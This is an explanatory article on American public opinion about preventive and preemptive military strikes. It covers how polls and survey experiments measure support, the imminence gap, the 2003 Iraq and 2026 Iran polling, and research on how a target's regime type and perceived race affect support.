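# Public and Allied Support for Preventive and Preemptive Military Strikes

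## What separates a preventive strike from a preemptive one, and how support is measured

States sometimes attack first and justify it as self-defence, arguing that waiting would have been worse. Writers on war call such a strike preemptive if it is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the state believes is about to happen, and preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability, most often a nuclear weapon, that could be dangerous later. American pollsters have asked about such strikes since at least 2002, when the United States was debating an invasion of Iraq, and political scientists have run experiments to find out which features of a strike raise or lower support. The results are easy to misread because officials and pollsters use the two terms loosely, and because a question about force in general does not measure the same thing as a question about a war already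 under way.

### Two motives for striking first

The political scientist Jack Levy gives the usual statement of the difference. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, quotes him as calling preemption "a tactical response to an immediate threat" and prevention a "strategic response to a long-term threat". A preemptive attack hits forces the enemy already has, before it can mobilise and deploy them, while a preventive attack is meant to stop future forces from emerging, in practice by hitting the reactors, laboratories and factories they might come from.

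Two Israeli attacks illustrate the difference. Israel struck preemptively in 1967, when Egyptian troops were massing in the Sinai and an invasion looked imminent. Its 1981 attack on Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was still building, was preventive. Israeli leaders expected the reactor to become central to a weapons programme that would eventually shift the balance of power between the two countries.

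*Striking First*, a 2006 monograph from the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose clients include the US military, says that a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. They therefore need different information. A government considering preemption can count the tanks and aircraft across the border, but it is hard to tell whether the rival has really decided to attack. A government considering prevention has to forecast weapons that do not yet exist, and it tends to infer the rival's intentions from general patterns such as its type of regime. The public has to make the same judgements with much less information.

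Some cases are hard to classify as either preventive or preemptive. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, points out that a state might be almost certain of an attack but have no idea whether it will come tomorrow or next month. Osirak was somewhat ambiguous too, because the threat was distant but Israel believed it would soon lose the chance to remove it. Imminence depends on both how soon the feared attack will come and how sure anyone can be that it will. If a survey question specifies only one of these, respondents have to make their own assumption about the other.

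*Striking First* also describes the 1967 war as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century. Preventive wars are also rare, but less so. Almost every real operation that a pollster could ask about is either preventive or only disputably preemptive, so evidence about support for clearly preemptive strikes has to come mostly from hypothetical cases.

### The word "preemptive" in official statements

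Governments have a legal reason to call a strike preemptive. According to *Striking First*, international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one. Scholars at the Israel Democracy Institute recall that the UN Security Council did not accept the Osirak raid as self-defence. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 nonetheless used "preemption" for attacks on threats "before they are fully formed", which is prevention by Levy's definition.

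The same thing happened on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the attack pre-emptive (Reuters, *Israel says it launched pre-emptive attack against Iran*, 2026; Mazumdaru, *Israel says launched 'preemptive' strike against Iran*, 2026), yet the two governments' earlier warnings had been about Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, argued instead that the threat was imminent because Israel was about to strike and Iran would probably respond by hitting American bases (Just Security, *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*). His argument does describe an immediate threat, but an ally's own plans had created it.

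Many Americans did not accept the label. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) reviewed US polls from the first two months of the war. In a Fox News poll at the start of the war, 61% agreed that Iran posed "a real national security threat". In a Quinnipiac poll a few days later, 59% said that Iran had not posed an imminent military threat. If both figures are about right, at least some Americans saw Iran as a real threat but not an imminent one, a distinction that the official label blurs.

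### Three ways of asking

A principle question is about when force is right in general and names no country or operation. Pew Research Center's *Americans are split on the principle of pre-emptive military force* (2017) contains the best-known example, a question about using force against countries that may seriously threaten the United States but have not attacked it. Twelve per cent of Americans said this can often be justified, 38% said sometimes, 28% rarely and 20% never. Pew used "pre-emptive" in the headline, but the question did not mention an imminent attack, and "may seriously threaten" fits a half-built reactor at least as well as a massing army. The data therefore cannot be used to distinguish respondents who were thinking of the Sinai from those who were thinking of Osirak.

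Such a question can track a general disposition over many years. The share answering "often" or "sometimes" fell from 67% in May 2003, weeks after the invasion of Iraq began, to 52% by November 2009. But people asked about force in general seem to think of the force they have recently seen. In May 2003, 57% of Democrats thought that such force could often or sometimes be justified; by January 2007, with the same Republican president in office, 59% of them said it rarely or never could.

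Support for using force in principle also does not reliably indicate how many people will support a particular strike. Smeltz, Kafura and El Baz (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Congress' Approval Needed for US Strikes in Iran*, report that 72% of Americans would in principle use US troops to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons. In their own survey, fielded as the 2026 war began, 39% favoured using troops to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities. In 2002, support was higher for the specific case than for the general policy. Silverstone cites a poll in which Americans preferred deterrence (threatening a response that the target can avoid by holding back) to preemption by 66% to 25% as a way of handling hostile states, while polls on Iraq itself never found less than half the public in favour of using force to remove Saddam Hussein.

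A hypothetical question states some facts and asks what the country should do if they hold. Pollsters can change one fact and see how support changes. In a January 2003 poll that Silverstone reports, 76% favoured force if UN inspectors found Iraq hiding weapons of mass destruction, 46% if they found only a hidden ability to make such weapons easily, and 29% if they found no weapons but Iraq could not prove it had none. However, these questions ask respondents to assume a certainty they would not have in a real crisis. Pew Research Center (2009), for example, asked about using force if it were certain that Iran had produced a nuclear weapon. In practice, a government would assert this, its opponents would dispute it, and the public would have to decide whom to believe.

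Hypothetical questions also reach people who have not made up their minds. Days before the 2026 war, YouGov's *Few Americans support USA military action against Iran* (2026) found that 29% favoured using force to overthrow Iran's leader and 39% opposed it, which leaves about a third on neither side. A government would like to know how those people will respond once the bombing starts, but the poll cannot measure that.

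Approval questions ask about an operation under way, often with little detail. Marist Poll's *War with Iran, March 2026* (2026) asked, "How much do you support or oppose United States military action in Iran?" Because respondents are judging a real event with real casualties, their answers come closest to the political reaction a government faces. But Marist's wording names no target, purpose or threat, and a respondent may be judging the president or the price of petrol. In the first days of the war, YouGov (2026) asked whether the action was "justified or unjustified", and a person could reasonably think a strike justified and still oppose it as unwise. Naming the target may also matter. Smeltz and colleagues found 49% support for airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities, while a CNN poll at almost the same time found 41% approving of the less specific "decision to take military action in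 Iran".

All three kinds of question record what people say, and respondents face no consequences for their answers. Before the Iraq war, 70% of Americans told pollsters they worried at least a fair amount about Iraqi civilian casualties. Silverstone contrasts this with the work of the political scientist John Mueller, who found similar answers in earlier conflicts but also found that the number of enemy civilians killed did not affect support for those wars.

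### Survey experiments

Differences between polls can have several causes that are hard to separate. Ramsay and Gallagher observe that "war" drew less support in the Iran polls than "military action" or "military strikes". But YouGov was the only pollster to use "war" in its regular question, and its results with that word (34%, then 31%) date from April, when support had been falling for weeks. In March, YouGov had asked about "attacks on Iran" and found 35% support. The lower support in April may be due to the wording or the later date.

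In a survey experiment, a computer randomly gives each respondent one of two versions of a question. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, age, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

The versions are often vignettes, which are short invented scenarios. Suppose 1,000 people read about a hostile country with a growing missile force. Half read that it will probably attack within days, and half that it will probably attack in about five years. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second support a strike, the treatment effect is the difference, 15 percentage points. The effect would be the same if support were 35% and 20%, although a strike would then be unpopular in both groups.

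Vignettes are hard to write because changing when a threat will arrive can also change how certain it seems. If the second group had read only that the country "could" attack in five years, the versions would have differed in certainty as well as timing, and the measured effect would have combined the two. Even with "probably" in both versions, respondents may assume that an attack days away is more certain. Careful researchers state the same probability in every version or ask respondents afterwards what they assumed.

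A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Each respondent might compare two possible strikes, for which a computer randomly chooses how close the threat is, what kind of government the target has, how many soldiers will probably die and whether allies approve. After thousands of such comparisons, the researcher averages support over all the strikes with a given feature, such as allied approval, and subtracts the average over all the strikes without it. This puts the effects of very different considerations on one scale. But each estimate averages over every combination of the other features, including some that would never occur, so it may not hold for the combination a government actually faces.

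Random assignment supports causal conclusions only within the survey. Respondents all read the vignette's key fact, hear nobody dispute it, and answer about a minute later. In a real crisis, many people never hear the fact, and those who do usually hear party leaders arguing about it. Treatment effects are therefore a better guide to the direction in which a fact would move opinion than to how far it would move it.

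### Sampling error

Any survey of a sample will miss the true figure by some amount because of chance in who is selected. For a share p among n randomly chosen respondents, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With a result of 50% and 1,000 respondents, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 47% to 53%. With 20 respondents, the margin is 22 points and the range is 28% to 72%, so an even split is compatible with a large majority on either side. The same formula applies to small subgroups within a large poll.

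Comparing groups takes even more people. With two groups of 500, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 6 points, small enough to show the invented 15-point effect above clearly but not a 5-point one. The same limit applies to the poll by Smeltz and colleagues, which was under way when the first strikes began on 28 February 2026. Support for airstrikes was 49% among those who answered before the strikes and 50% among those who answered after. If the 1,018 respondents divided about evenly between the two periods, the poll rules out a rise of ten points but could have missed a rise of four or five.

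Published margins of error tend to be somewhat wider than the formula gives, probably because pollsters count some answers more heavily to make the sample match the population, which reduces precision. Marist Poll, for example, reported 2.8 points for 1,591 respondents, where the formula gives 2.5. Gallup (2026) includes this loss of precision in its margins and warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add further error, which can be larger than the margin itself. In the first days of the Iran war, Fox News found 50% approval of "the current U.S. military action", nine points above CNN's 41%. If each had interviewed about 1,000 people, chance alone would seldom have put them more than four or five points apart, so much of the gap probably came from differences in wording, interviewing method or the population sampled.

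## How much an imminent threat raises support

The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1992 that democracies do not start preventive wars, because their citizens will not accept them. He held that every great power that had launched one, from Sparta to Nazi Germany, was nondemocratic. If public opinion is the reason, support for striking first should be low while an attack is distant and much higher once it is imminent. American polls fit that prediction well on questions about a general rule, but much less well on questions about a country building weapons.

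Silverstone, who tested the claim against the debate over Iraq, finds two reasons in it for opposing preventive war. First, a preventive war brings certain deaths and expense now to avoid a later war that may never come, and a leader who fights one can never prove that the later war would have been worse, so voters have little to reward. Second, citizens of a liberal state find it morally repugnant to kill people who have not attacked them just because future safety is assumed to require it. An imminent attack weakens both objections, since the deaths and expense of war are then coming anyway and the killing looks like self-defence. So if imminence raises support, researchers cannot tell from that alone which objection people had.

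Early Cold War polls look like strong evidence for Schweller. In August 1954, 76% of Americans rejected going to war with the Soviet Union while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons, and 13% agreed with it. Two months later, 64% told Gallup that a major war was bound to come sooner or later. If both figures are about right, at least two in five Americans expected a war but still did not want to start it on better terms. Silverstone, however, doubts that the period is a fair test. The war would have been nuclear, with enormous civilian deaths and a Soviet counterattack on Europe at least. The pollsters did not ask people why they rejected it, so they may have objected to the casualties rather than to preventive war in principle.

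Most Americans supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a conventional war against a much weaker state, so Americans do not always oppose attacking without an imminent threat. Their support does not show whether they had no objection to doing so or had one and set it aside.

### The rule most Americans chose

The most direct evidence comes from the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Views 2004*, which surveyed the American public and a separate sample of foreign policy leaders. Respondents chose which of four conditions came closest to their view of when a country, acting alone, has a right to start a war against a state that might threaten it.

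| When a country may go to war on its own | Public | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| If it has strong evidence that the other country is acquiring weapons of mass destruction that it could use at some point in the future | 17% | 10% |
| Only if it has strong evidence that it is in imminent danger of attack | 53% | 61% |
| Only if the other country attacks first | 24% | 25% |
| Never | 4% | 2% |

Anyone who would accept a war over future weapons would presumably also accept one to stop an imminent attack. If so, 70% of the public accepted preemptive war and 17% accepted preventive war, a gap of 53 percentage points. Among leaders, the gap was 61 points.

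The answers were similar when the threat came from terrorists. Less than three years after the September 11 attacks, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations asked when the United States would have the right, without UN approval, to overthrow a government giving substantial support to a terrorist group. Only 11% would allow it if the group might pose a threat at some point, while 58% required strong evidence of an imminent threat. Another 26% said the United States would always need UN approval first.

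The 53 points cannot be attributed to imminence alone. Respondents saw all the conditions together and had to pick one, which draws attention to the contrast between them, and people unsure of their view often choose a middle option. The conditions also differ in more than timing. The first two both mention strong evidence, but in one the evidence is of a weapons programme and in the other of a coming attack, so a respondent who wanted near certainty of an attack would choose the imminent version even if timing did not matter to them. The right also belonged to "countries", including ones Americans fear, and some people who would support the United States bombing a reactor may not want every other country to have the same right.

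Leaders were somewhat stricter than the public, and other surveys found similar differences. Pew Research Center found members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American association of foreign policy professionals, less willing than the public to use force against countries that may threaten the United States but have not attacked. In its 2017 poll, 62% of people with postgraduate degrees said such force was rarely or never justified, compared with 48% of all adults. These groups differ from the public in both expertise and political leanings, and either might explain the results.

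Pew Research Center's *Foreign Policy Attitudes Now Driven by 9/11 and Iraq* reported that 60% of Americans in July 2004 thought preemptive force could at least sometimes be justified. That figure is better compared with the 70% who accepted preemptive war than with the 17% who accepted preventive war, because Pew's regular question doesn't specify how near the threat is. Respondents could say "sometimes" to Pew and still choose the imminence condition in the Chicago survey.

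### What happens to the rule in a particular case

Silverstone (2004), in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*, describes a telephone survey designed to find out whether people still oppose attacking without an imminent threat when they hear more about the danger. A polling firm interviewed 800 registered voters between 10 and 13 November 2003. Interviewers first asked about policy in general, and 76% agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat, while 18% disagreed. They then asked about using force against a state suspected of developing weapons of mass destruction, again with no imminent threat, and 50% supported force while 43% opposed it. Finally, they named Iran as a state suspected of developing nuclear weapons and specified that there was no evidence that it planned to use them or threaten anyone with them. In that case, 47% supported force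 and 43% opposed it.

These totals mean that some respondents were inconsistent. If 76% accepted the rule and 50% then supported force against a state that posed no imminent threat, at least 26% of the sample, or about a third of those who accepted the rule, did both.

Respondents could have made an exception for several reasons. In the general question, they learn only that the target poses no imminent threat, which is a reason not to attack. The mention of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons gives them a reason to attack, because misjudging the threat would be much more harmful. Some may also have thought that an attack with such weapons would come without a visible mobilisation. President George W. Bush had been making that argument since June 2002, when he told graduating cadets that those who wait for threats to materialise fully "will have waited too long". Others may not have believed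 the interviewer's statement that the threat was not imminent, for example because they thought Iran was always dangerous.

Congress provides the clearest case of people stating the rule and then departing from it. Silverstone read the complete transcripts of the October 2002 debate on authorising force against Iraq and recorded the reasons each member gave. In the House, 23% of those who spoke rejected preventive war on principle. In the Senate, 22 members did so, but nine of them voted for the resolution. Senator Richard Durbin proposed an amendment that would have replaced the "continuing threat posed by Iraq" with an "imminent threat" as the ground for war. Thirty senators voted for it, and after it failed, eight of them voted to authorise force anyway. (The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005), a synopsis of the project, gives the impression that all 22 senators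 refused to approve the war, but the vote counts in the longer paper show otherwise.) Politicians have motives that survey respondents lack, and an election was a month away. Still, these senators had thought about the distinction and said publicly that it mattered before they set it aside in a real vote.

Most supporters of the resolution admitted that the danger from Iraq was hard to prove and not immediate. But 71% of supporters in the House and 68% in the Senate cited terrorism, referring to the memory of September 11 or the fear that Iraq would give weapons to terrorists. Fewer than a quarter in either chamber based their case on Iraq's weapons alone.

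The public seems to have reasoned in a similar way. In polling from autumn 2002, 86% of the war's supporters and 70% of its opponents thought Iraq had nuclear weapons or was close to having them. The gap was much wider on whether Saddam Hussein had a role in the September 11 attacks, which 79% of supporters and 42% of opponents believed. For people who believed this, the war was at least partly retaliation for an attack that had already happened. Support for invading Iraq therefore probably overstates how many Americans accept preventive war as such. Silverstone's question about Iran is less affected by this problem, and the public split almost evenly on it.

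### Principle, effectiveness and party

Pew Research Center's *Domestic Concerns Will Vie With Terrorism in Fall* (2002) reports that Americans preferred deterrence to preemption by 66% to 25%, although majorities of the 1,212 adults interviewed called both policies effective (74% for deterrence and 63% for preemptive strikes). Even people who rated preemptive strikes as the more effective policy preferred deterrence, by 50% to 43%. Doubt about whether strikes work does not explain that preference. These people may have had a moral objection, but the poll does not prove it, because they could also have thought that a strike would work but have more drawbacks than a threat.

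The preference also barely varied by party. Conservative Republicans chose deterrence by 65% to 30% and liberal Democrats by 70% to 22%. That agreement had gone by November 2003, when party and ideology were the best predictors of the answers to every question in Silverstone's survey. Large majorities of conservatives and Republicans favoured force, and similarly large majorities of liberals and Democrats opposed it. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but a Republican president had begun a preventive war between the two surveys. In July 2004, 83% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that force against countries that had not attacked could often or sometimes be justified. It appears that much of the public held views on striking first that were not tied to party until the war.

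Silverstone acknowledges that the survey measured opinion at only one point in time, and that answers about using force mix people's ethical views with their guesses about casualties and success and their trust in the sitting president. Respondents also had no chance to explain their answers, and Silverstone planned focus groups to find out why conservatives and liberals answered so differently.

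### How much of the shift comes from the questionnaire

The order of the questions, which Silverstone arranged from most abstract to most specific, may also partly explain the fall from 76% agreement with the rule to an even split. People who have just endorsed a rule may want to stay consistent with it, which would lower support for force in the later questions. But increasingly alarming follow-ups may also suggest to respondents that they are expected to make exceptions, which would raise support. There is no way to tell which effect was stronger without a second group that heard the questions in a different order.

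The wording may also have affected the answers. People tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, particularly reasonable-sounding ones about what their country should not do, so the 76% may be somewhat inflated. The interviewer's term for the action also matters. Silverstone summarises the opening question as being about avoiding "the use of force", whereas the Carnegie Council synopsis has "attack", which sounds more like aggression.

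A Gallup poll from October 2002 shows that question order can't be the whole explanation, at least for Iraq. Carroll reports in *Should the U.S. Military Strike First?* that Gallup asked half of 1,502 adults whether the United States would be justified in striking first against "any country" that had not attacked it, and asked the other half the same about Iraq. Forty per cent said yes for any country and two-thirds said yes for Iraq. Nobody in the Iraq group had first answered the general question, so it could not have influenced their answers. The gap was about 26 points, and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 5 points with about 750 people in each half. Asking about a particular country rather than any country does raise support for striking first, sometimes by a lot. But Gallup asked this days before Congress voted on the war, so answers about Iraq also reflected what respondents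 had heard in months of debate, including claims about how urgent the danger was.

### Threats ranked from near to distant

The surveys discussed so far compare imminent threats with all others. Anderson and Reiss (2018), in *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 1*, distinguished more levels of threat. They showed an online sample of about 1,000 Americans six possible actions by an unnamed foreign state, in random order, and asked them to select every one that would justify the United States using military force with congressional approval. The actions ranged from attempting a military strike, through taking steps to initiate one, positioning forces and making verbal threats, to improving the state's capability to strike.

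If the state attempted a strike, 47.2% of respondents thought force was justified, compared with 7.9% if it merely improved its capability. For the actions in between, support fell as the threat became less imminent, in every variant of the question that Anderson and Reiss ran. Americans therefore do not seem to divide threats into just two kinds.

The percentages are less reliable than their order. Nearly a third of respondents chose "none of the above", even though one of the options was an attempted attack on the United States. Anderson and Reiss doubt that a third of Americans are pacifists and suspect that some people chose it to get through a wordy question. The survey also appeared when people were trying to reach other websites, and 77.2% of those who saw it opted out. In addition, the two ends of the scale don't correspond well to preemption and prevention. Using force against a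 state that has already attempted a strike is ordinary self-defence rather than preemption. At the other end, "improving capability" describes what most armies do every year, which is far less alarming than a hostile government getting its first nuclear weapon.

In *Law and Public Intuition on the Use of Force, Part 2*, Anderson and Reiss (2018) repeated the questions with a nuclear threat in place of a conventional one. Hardly any respondents relaxed the demand for imminence, although governments have argued for relaxing it when waiting could mean losing a city. For most actions, support for a conventional military response rose by between zero and three points, mostly within the margin of error. Support was marginally lower when a state was positioning its forces for a nuclear strike.

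Anderson and Reiss's result is compatible with Silverstone's survey, where half the voters backed force once interviewers mentioned weapons of mass destruction, because the two studies asked about different uses of force. Anderson and Reiss asked about threats from existing nuclear forces. They say they left out strikes to prevent or destroy another country's nuclear capacity because these would have required a different survey. In Silverstone's questions, the purpose of force was to stop the weapons. A respondent could consistently oppose attacking a rival that upgrades its missiles but support attacking one that is still building its first bomb, since only in the second case can a strike keep the country from becoming a nuclear power. Anderson and Reiss do show that calling a distant threat nuclear is not enough by itself to make people treat it as imminent.

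### Why 17% and 72% can both be true

The Chicago survey's July 2025 results look like a reversal from 2004, when only 17% chose the preventive condition for war. Dong, Smeltz and El Baz report in *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* that 72% of Americans would use US troops to stop countries from obtaining nuclear weapons, and 69% to stop countries from supporting terrorist groups. They classify both as preventive uses of force.

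Most of the difference between the 2004 and 2025 results already appears within the 2004 survey, so it can be explained without two decades of changing opinion. In that survey, the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations also asked whether a country should have the right to "use military force", without UN approval, to prevent another from acquiring nuclear weapons. Fifty per cent said yes and 44% said no. Support was 70% if the UN Security Council authorised the force. Support within the 2004 survey therefore ranged from 17% to 70% depending on the wording and circumstances, and the higher figure is practically the same as the 2025 result.

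Part of the change is in the action described. "Going to war" suggests an invasion, while the Council's analysts thought some people took "military force" to mean a limited bombing raid. "Using troops" also leaves the size of the operation open. Another part is in the alternatives offered. In 2004, people who accepted force in some circumstances could choose imminent danger as the condition, and most did. In 2025, respondents judged the use of troops for one purpose at a time and had no stricter condition to choose. Someone who insists on imminence could still say yes if they imagined a hostile state about to complete a bomb. The actor also differs, because the 2004 question was about a right for all countries and the 2025 question was about American troops.

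Recent events may have raised support slightly. The 2025 survey began a month after President Trump ordered strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites, and Republican support for using troops against states trying to acquire such weapons was 90%, up from 82% in 2018. Support among the public as a whole rose from 70% to 72%, but only half of the 2,148 respondents answered this set of questions in 2025, so that rise is well within sampling error.

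Dong and colleagues note that general questions about using force usually find more support than specific ones, while Silverstone found the opposite. Both can be true because the effect of adding detail depends on what the general question already mentions and what the detail adds. In 2025, the general question mentioned a popular aim, and the specific one added an adversary and the prospect of a fight. 81% would use troops to defend allies, but 52% would use them to defend South Korea against North Korea. Silverstone's general question mentioned a reason against force, the lack of an imminent threat, and the details that followed gave people something to fear.

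The 72% overstates the support a government could expect for an actual strike, because it mainly measures how much people like the aim. The 17% understates it, because few real strikes on a weapons programme are wars of the kind the 2004 question suggests. The 47% support that Silverstone reports for force against Iran in 2003 is a more realistic guide, and it is close to the 49% that Smeltz and colleagues found for airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2026.

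### The experiment that is mostly missing

None of these surveys isolates imminence. That would require a survey experiment that changes only the expected date of the attack, and very few seem to have been published since 2015. Researchers have usually varied other things. Feinstein's *Pulling the Trigger* used an experiment to argue that perceived threats to the nation raise support for military action by feeding an inflated national pride. The experiment dealt with Iran's nuclear facilities, but it varied the rhetoric about the threat, not how soon an attack would come. Horschig (2021) tested whether reminders of their own death made Israelis and Americans more willing to endorse preemptive nuclear strikes. *A Matter of Principle* (Dill, Myers and Schubiger 2026) used a conjoint experiment to test whether the local population's consent affects American support for military interventions.

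An imminent threat is both closer in time and more certain than a distant one, and there is good reason to think that certainty accounts for much of the added support. In the January 2003 poll on Iraq, which gave no date for an Iraqi attack, support for force was 47 points higher if inspectors found hidden weapons than if they found none but Iraq could not prove it had none. That difference is nearly as large as the 53-point difference between preventive and preemptive war in the 2004 survey. People who require an imminent threat may mainly want proof, and would accept a strike to prevent an attack five years away if they were sure it was coming. Or perhaps they would think five years is long enough to try something else. Existing polls cannot distinguish between these two views.

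A fairly simple survey experiment could separate the effect of an attack's timing from the effect of its certainty. Each respondent would read one of four versions of a scenario, in which an attack is expected either within days or in about five years, and intelligence agencies consider it either almost certain or merely possible. With 400 people reading each version, the margin of error would be about 5 points for the overall effect of timing, and the same for certainty. Testing whether timing matters less when the attack is almost certain would take many more people, because it means comparing two differences, and the same 1,600 respondents would leave a margin of about 10 points. A fuller version would also vary how long the chance to strike will last, since people who hear that it is "now or never", as Israelis might have about Osirak, may respond much as they would to an approaching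 attack.

Even a well-designed experiment of this sort would measure what people think when they accept that an attack is near. But a government has to persuade them that it is, and many Americans were not persuaded in the case of Iran in 2026.

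## How the identity of the target changes support

In Gallup's 2002 poll, naming Iraq instead of "any country" raised support for striking first by about 26 points. Iraq was a dictatorship and an old enemy with a much weaker army, and a poll about a real country cannot show which of these mattered. Survey experiments about invented countries can separate the effects of such features, and political scientists have studied the country's system of government most.

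In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, Tomz and Weeks (2013) asked whether voters are especially reluctant to support a preventive strike on a nuclear programme when the target is another democracy. The question comes from the democratic peace, the observation that democracies almost never fight wars against each other. If voters restrained their leaders only because they dislike the burdens of war, democracies would be peaceful towards everyone, yet they have fought many wars against dictatorships.

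### An invented country six months from a bomb

Tomz and Weeks ran their experiment in opinion polls in the United States and the United Kingdom. Respondents read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months, after which it could launch nuclear attacks against any country in the world. The country's motives were unclear, and it had refused all requests to stop. Nothing in the scenario indicated that an attack was imminent.

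The vignette randomly varied four features of the country: whether it was a democracy, whether it was a military ally, how much it traded with the respondent's own country, and how strong its armed forces were. It described the country either as a democracy that showed every sign of remaining one or as a non-democracy that showed no sign of becoming one. Respondents then said whether they would favour attacking the country's nuclear development sites.

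In the American poll, support for a strike was 11.4 percentage points lower when the target country was a democracy (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 17.0). British respondents were also substantially less willing to strike a democracy. Because the four features varied independently, this gap cannot come from a belief that democracies are usually allies or good trading partners.

The effect of regime type is also too small to explain Gallup's result for Iraq by itself. Even if everyone who heard "any country" had pictured a democracy, an 11-point effect would account for less than half of the 26-point gap.

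### Threat and morality

To learn why democracy lowered support, Tomz and Weeks also asked respondents after the vignette how threatening the country seemed, whether a strike would be immoral, what it would cost and whether it would work. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment effect passes through an intermediate belief. If people think democracies are less threatening, and people who feel less threatened are less willing to strike, then lower perceived threat can explain part of the effect.

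Respondents were less willing to support a strike on a democracy, mainly because they saw a democracy with nuclear weapons as less dangerous than an autocracy with them and thought it was more wrong to attack. Expectations of high costs or failure explained little of the difference.

The first of these findings helps explain why the imminence of a threat is hard to separate from the identity of the country posing it. All respondents read the same timetable for the bomb and the same statement that the country's motives were unclear, but many apparently inferred those motives from what they believed about its government. A president who says that a hostile autocracy is about to get a bomb is therefore also telling the public something about how likely that country is to use it.

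The weak results for cost and success are less informative because the vignette left respondents little room to disagree about either. It specified the country's military strength, and the question included the claim that attacking now could prevent the country from making any nuclear weapons. Opponents of a strike would dispute that claim in a real debate.

The mediation results are also less certain than the 11-point effect. The experiment randomly assigned regime type but not respondents' beliefs about threat or morality. Someone who dislikes bombing a democracy for another reason may call it immoral afterwards to justify that reaction, and the analysis would wrongly treat morality as a cause.

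### Whether people read "democracy" as "white"

People may infer more from the word "democracy" than how a country chooses its government. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey repeated the experiment in a 2018 study and asked respondents to guess what else was true of the country. Those who had read about a democracy were more likely to guess that it was wealthy, Christian, mostly white, an American ally and a major trading partner. Tomz and Weeks had specified the country's alliances and trade, but not its racial makeup.

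Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that race explains much of the effect. They propose that Americans picture a white country when they read "democracy" and a non-white one when they read "not a democracy", and that this makes them reluctant to strike democracies and willing to strike non-democracies. They expected this pattern to be strongest among ethnocentric people, who think their own culture is superior to others.

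Rathbun and colleagues tested the idea on 1,626 American adults in April 2022. Every respondent read about a Christian non-ally that traded little with the United States and had forces half as strong as the American ones in the region. All were told whether the country was a democracy, and two-thirds were also told that its population was mostly white or mostly non-white. They reasoned that if people already assume democracies are white, the word "white" should change nothing, while "non-white" should reduce the benefit of being a democracy.

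A second survey of 2,659 adults, finished in October 2022, used a longer measure of ethnocentrism and omitted the white version so that more people would read each of the others. The table shows how support for a strike changed when the target was a democracy rather than an autocracy. Respondents rated their support from 1 (oppose strongly) to 5 (favour strongly), so a negative number means that they were less willing to strike a democracy.

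| Respondents | Race not mentioned | Mostly non-white country |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, everyone | −0.31 | −0.19 |
| First survey, more ethnocentric half | −0.52 | +0.13 |
| First survey, less ethnocentric half | −0.09 | −0.51 |
| Second survey, everyone | −0.56 | −0.31 |

In the first survey, the effect of democracy on support for a strike was −0.31 for white countries, the same as when the vignette did not mention race. For non-white countries, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The more ethnocentric half of the sample accounted for nearly all of the effect when race was not mentioned, and in that half the effect vanished if the country was non-white. The less ethnocentric half favoured democracies more if they were non-white, though that change was within sampling error. In the second survey, the effect was 45% smaller for non-white countries. This time, democracy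 also reduced support for a strike among less ethnocentric respondents (−0.40), but by less than among more ethnocentric respondents (−0.72).

Rathbun and colleagues also reanalysed the data from 2013, using hostility to immigration as a rough measure of ethnocentrism. People who scored low did not distinguish between democracies and autocracies, while at the high end the likelihood of endorsing force differed by 18 points. Rathbun's team found a similar pattern in a British survey by Johns and Davies, who had also varied the country's religion and found people more willing to attack an Islamic country than a Christian one.

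### The reply

Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalyzed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They point out that race can explain the effect of democracy only if reading "democracy" makes people more likely to think the country is white (by an amount α) and thinking it is white changes their support for a strike (by an amount β). In the simplest case, the total effect of democracy is α × β + γ, where α × β is the part due to race and γ is the rest.

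The evidence for α comes mostly from the study by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey. About 16% of people who read about a democracy thought the country was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6% of those who read about an autocracy. The difference is real, but most people in both groups did not picture a white country. They also might not have thought about race if the study hadn't asked about it. The same study asked respondents to write down at least five things about the country. Tomz and Weeks had two coders read hundreds of these answers without knowing which version each person had seen, and the coders found no mention of skin colour.

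If α is about 0.10, the difference between 16% and 6%, then race could explain the whole effect of −0.31 only if β were about −3, meaning that believing a country to be white lowered support by about three points on a five-point scale. To explain the −0.56 in the second survey, that belief would have to lower support by more than the length of the scale. The true α could be larger, since this estimate may miss some people who moved from "very unlikely" to "an even chance", but race would be the main explanation only if α were several times larger.

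Rathbun and colleagues also drew evidence from everyday English using word embeddings, which measure how similar the contexts of different words are in a large collection of text. They found that words about democracy were much closer to "white", "western", "caucasian" and "european" than to the same words with "non-" in front. But "western" and "european" are common in political news for reasons unrelated to skin colour. Tomz and Weeks instead used the US government's racial categories and examples, and found democracy closer to the Black and Hispanic terms than to the white ones.

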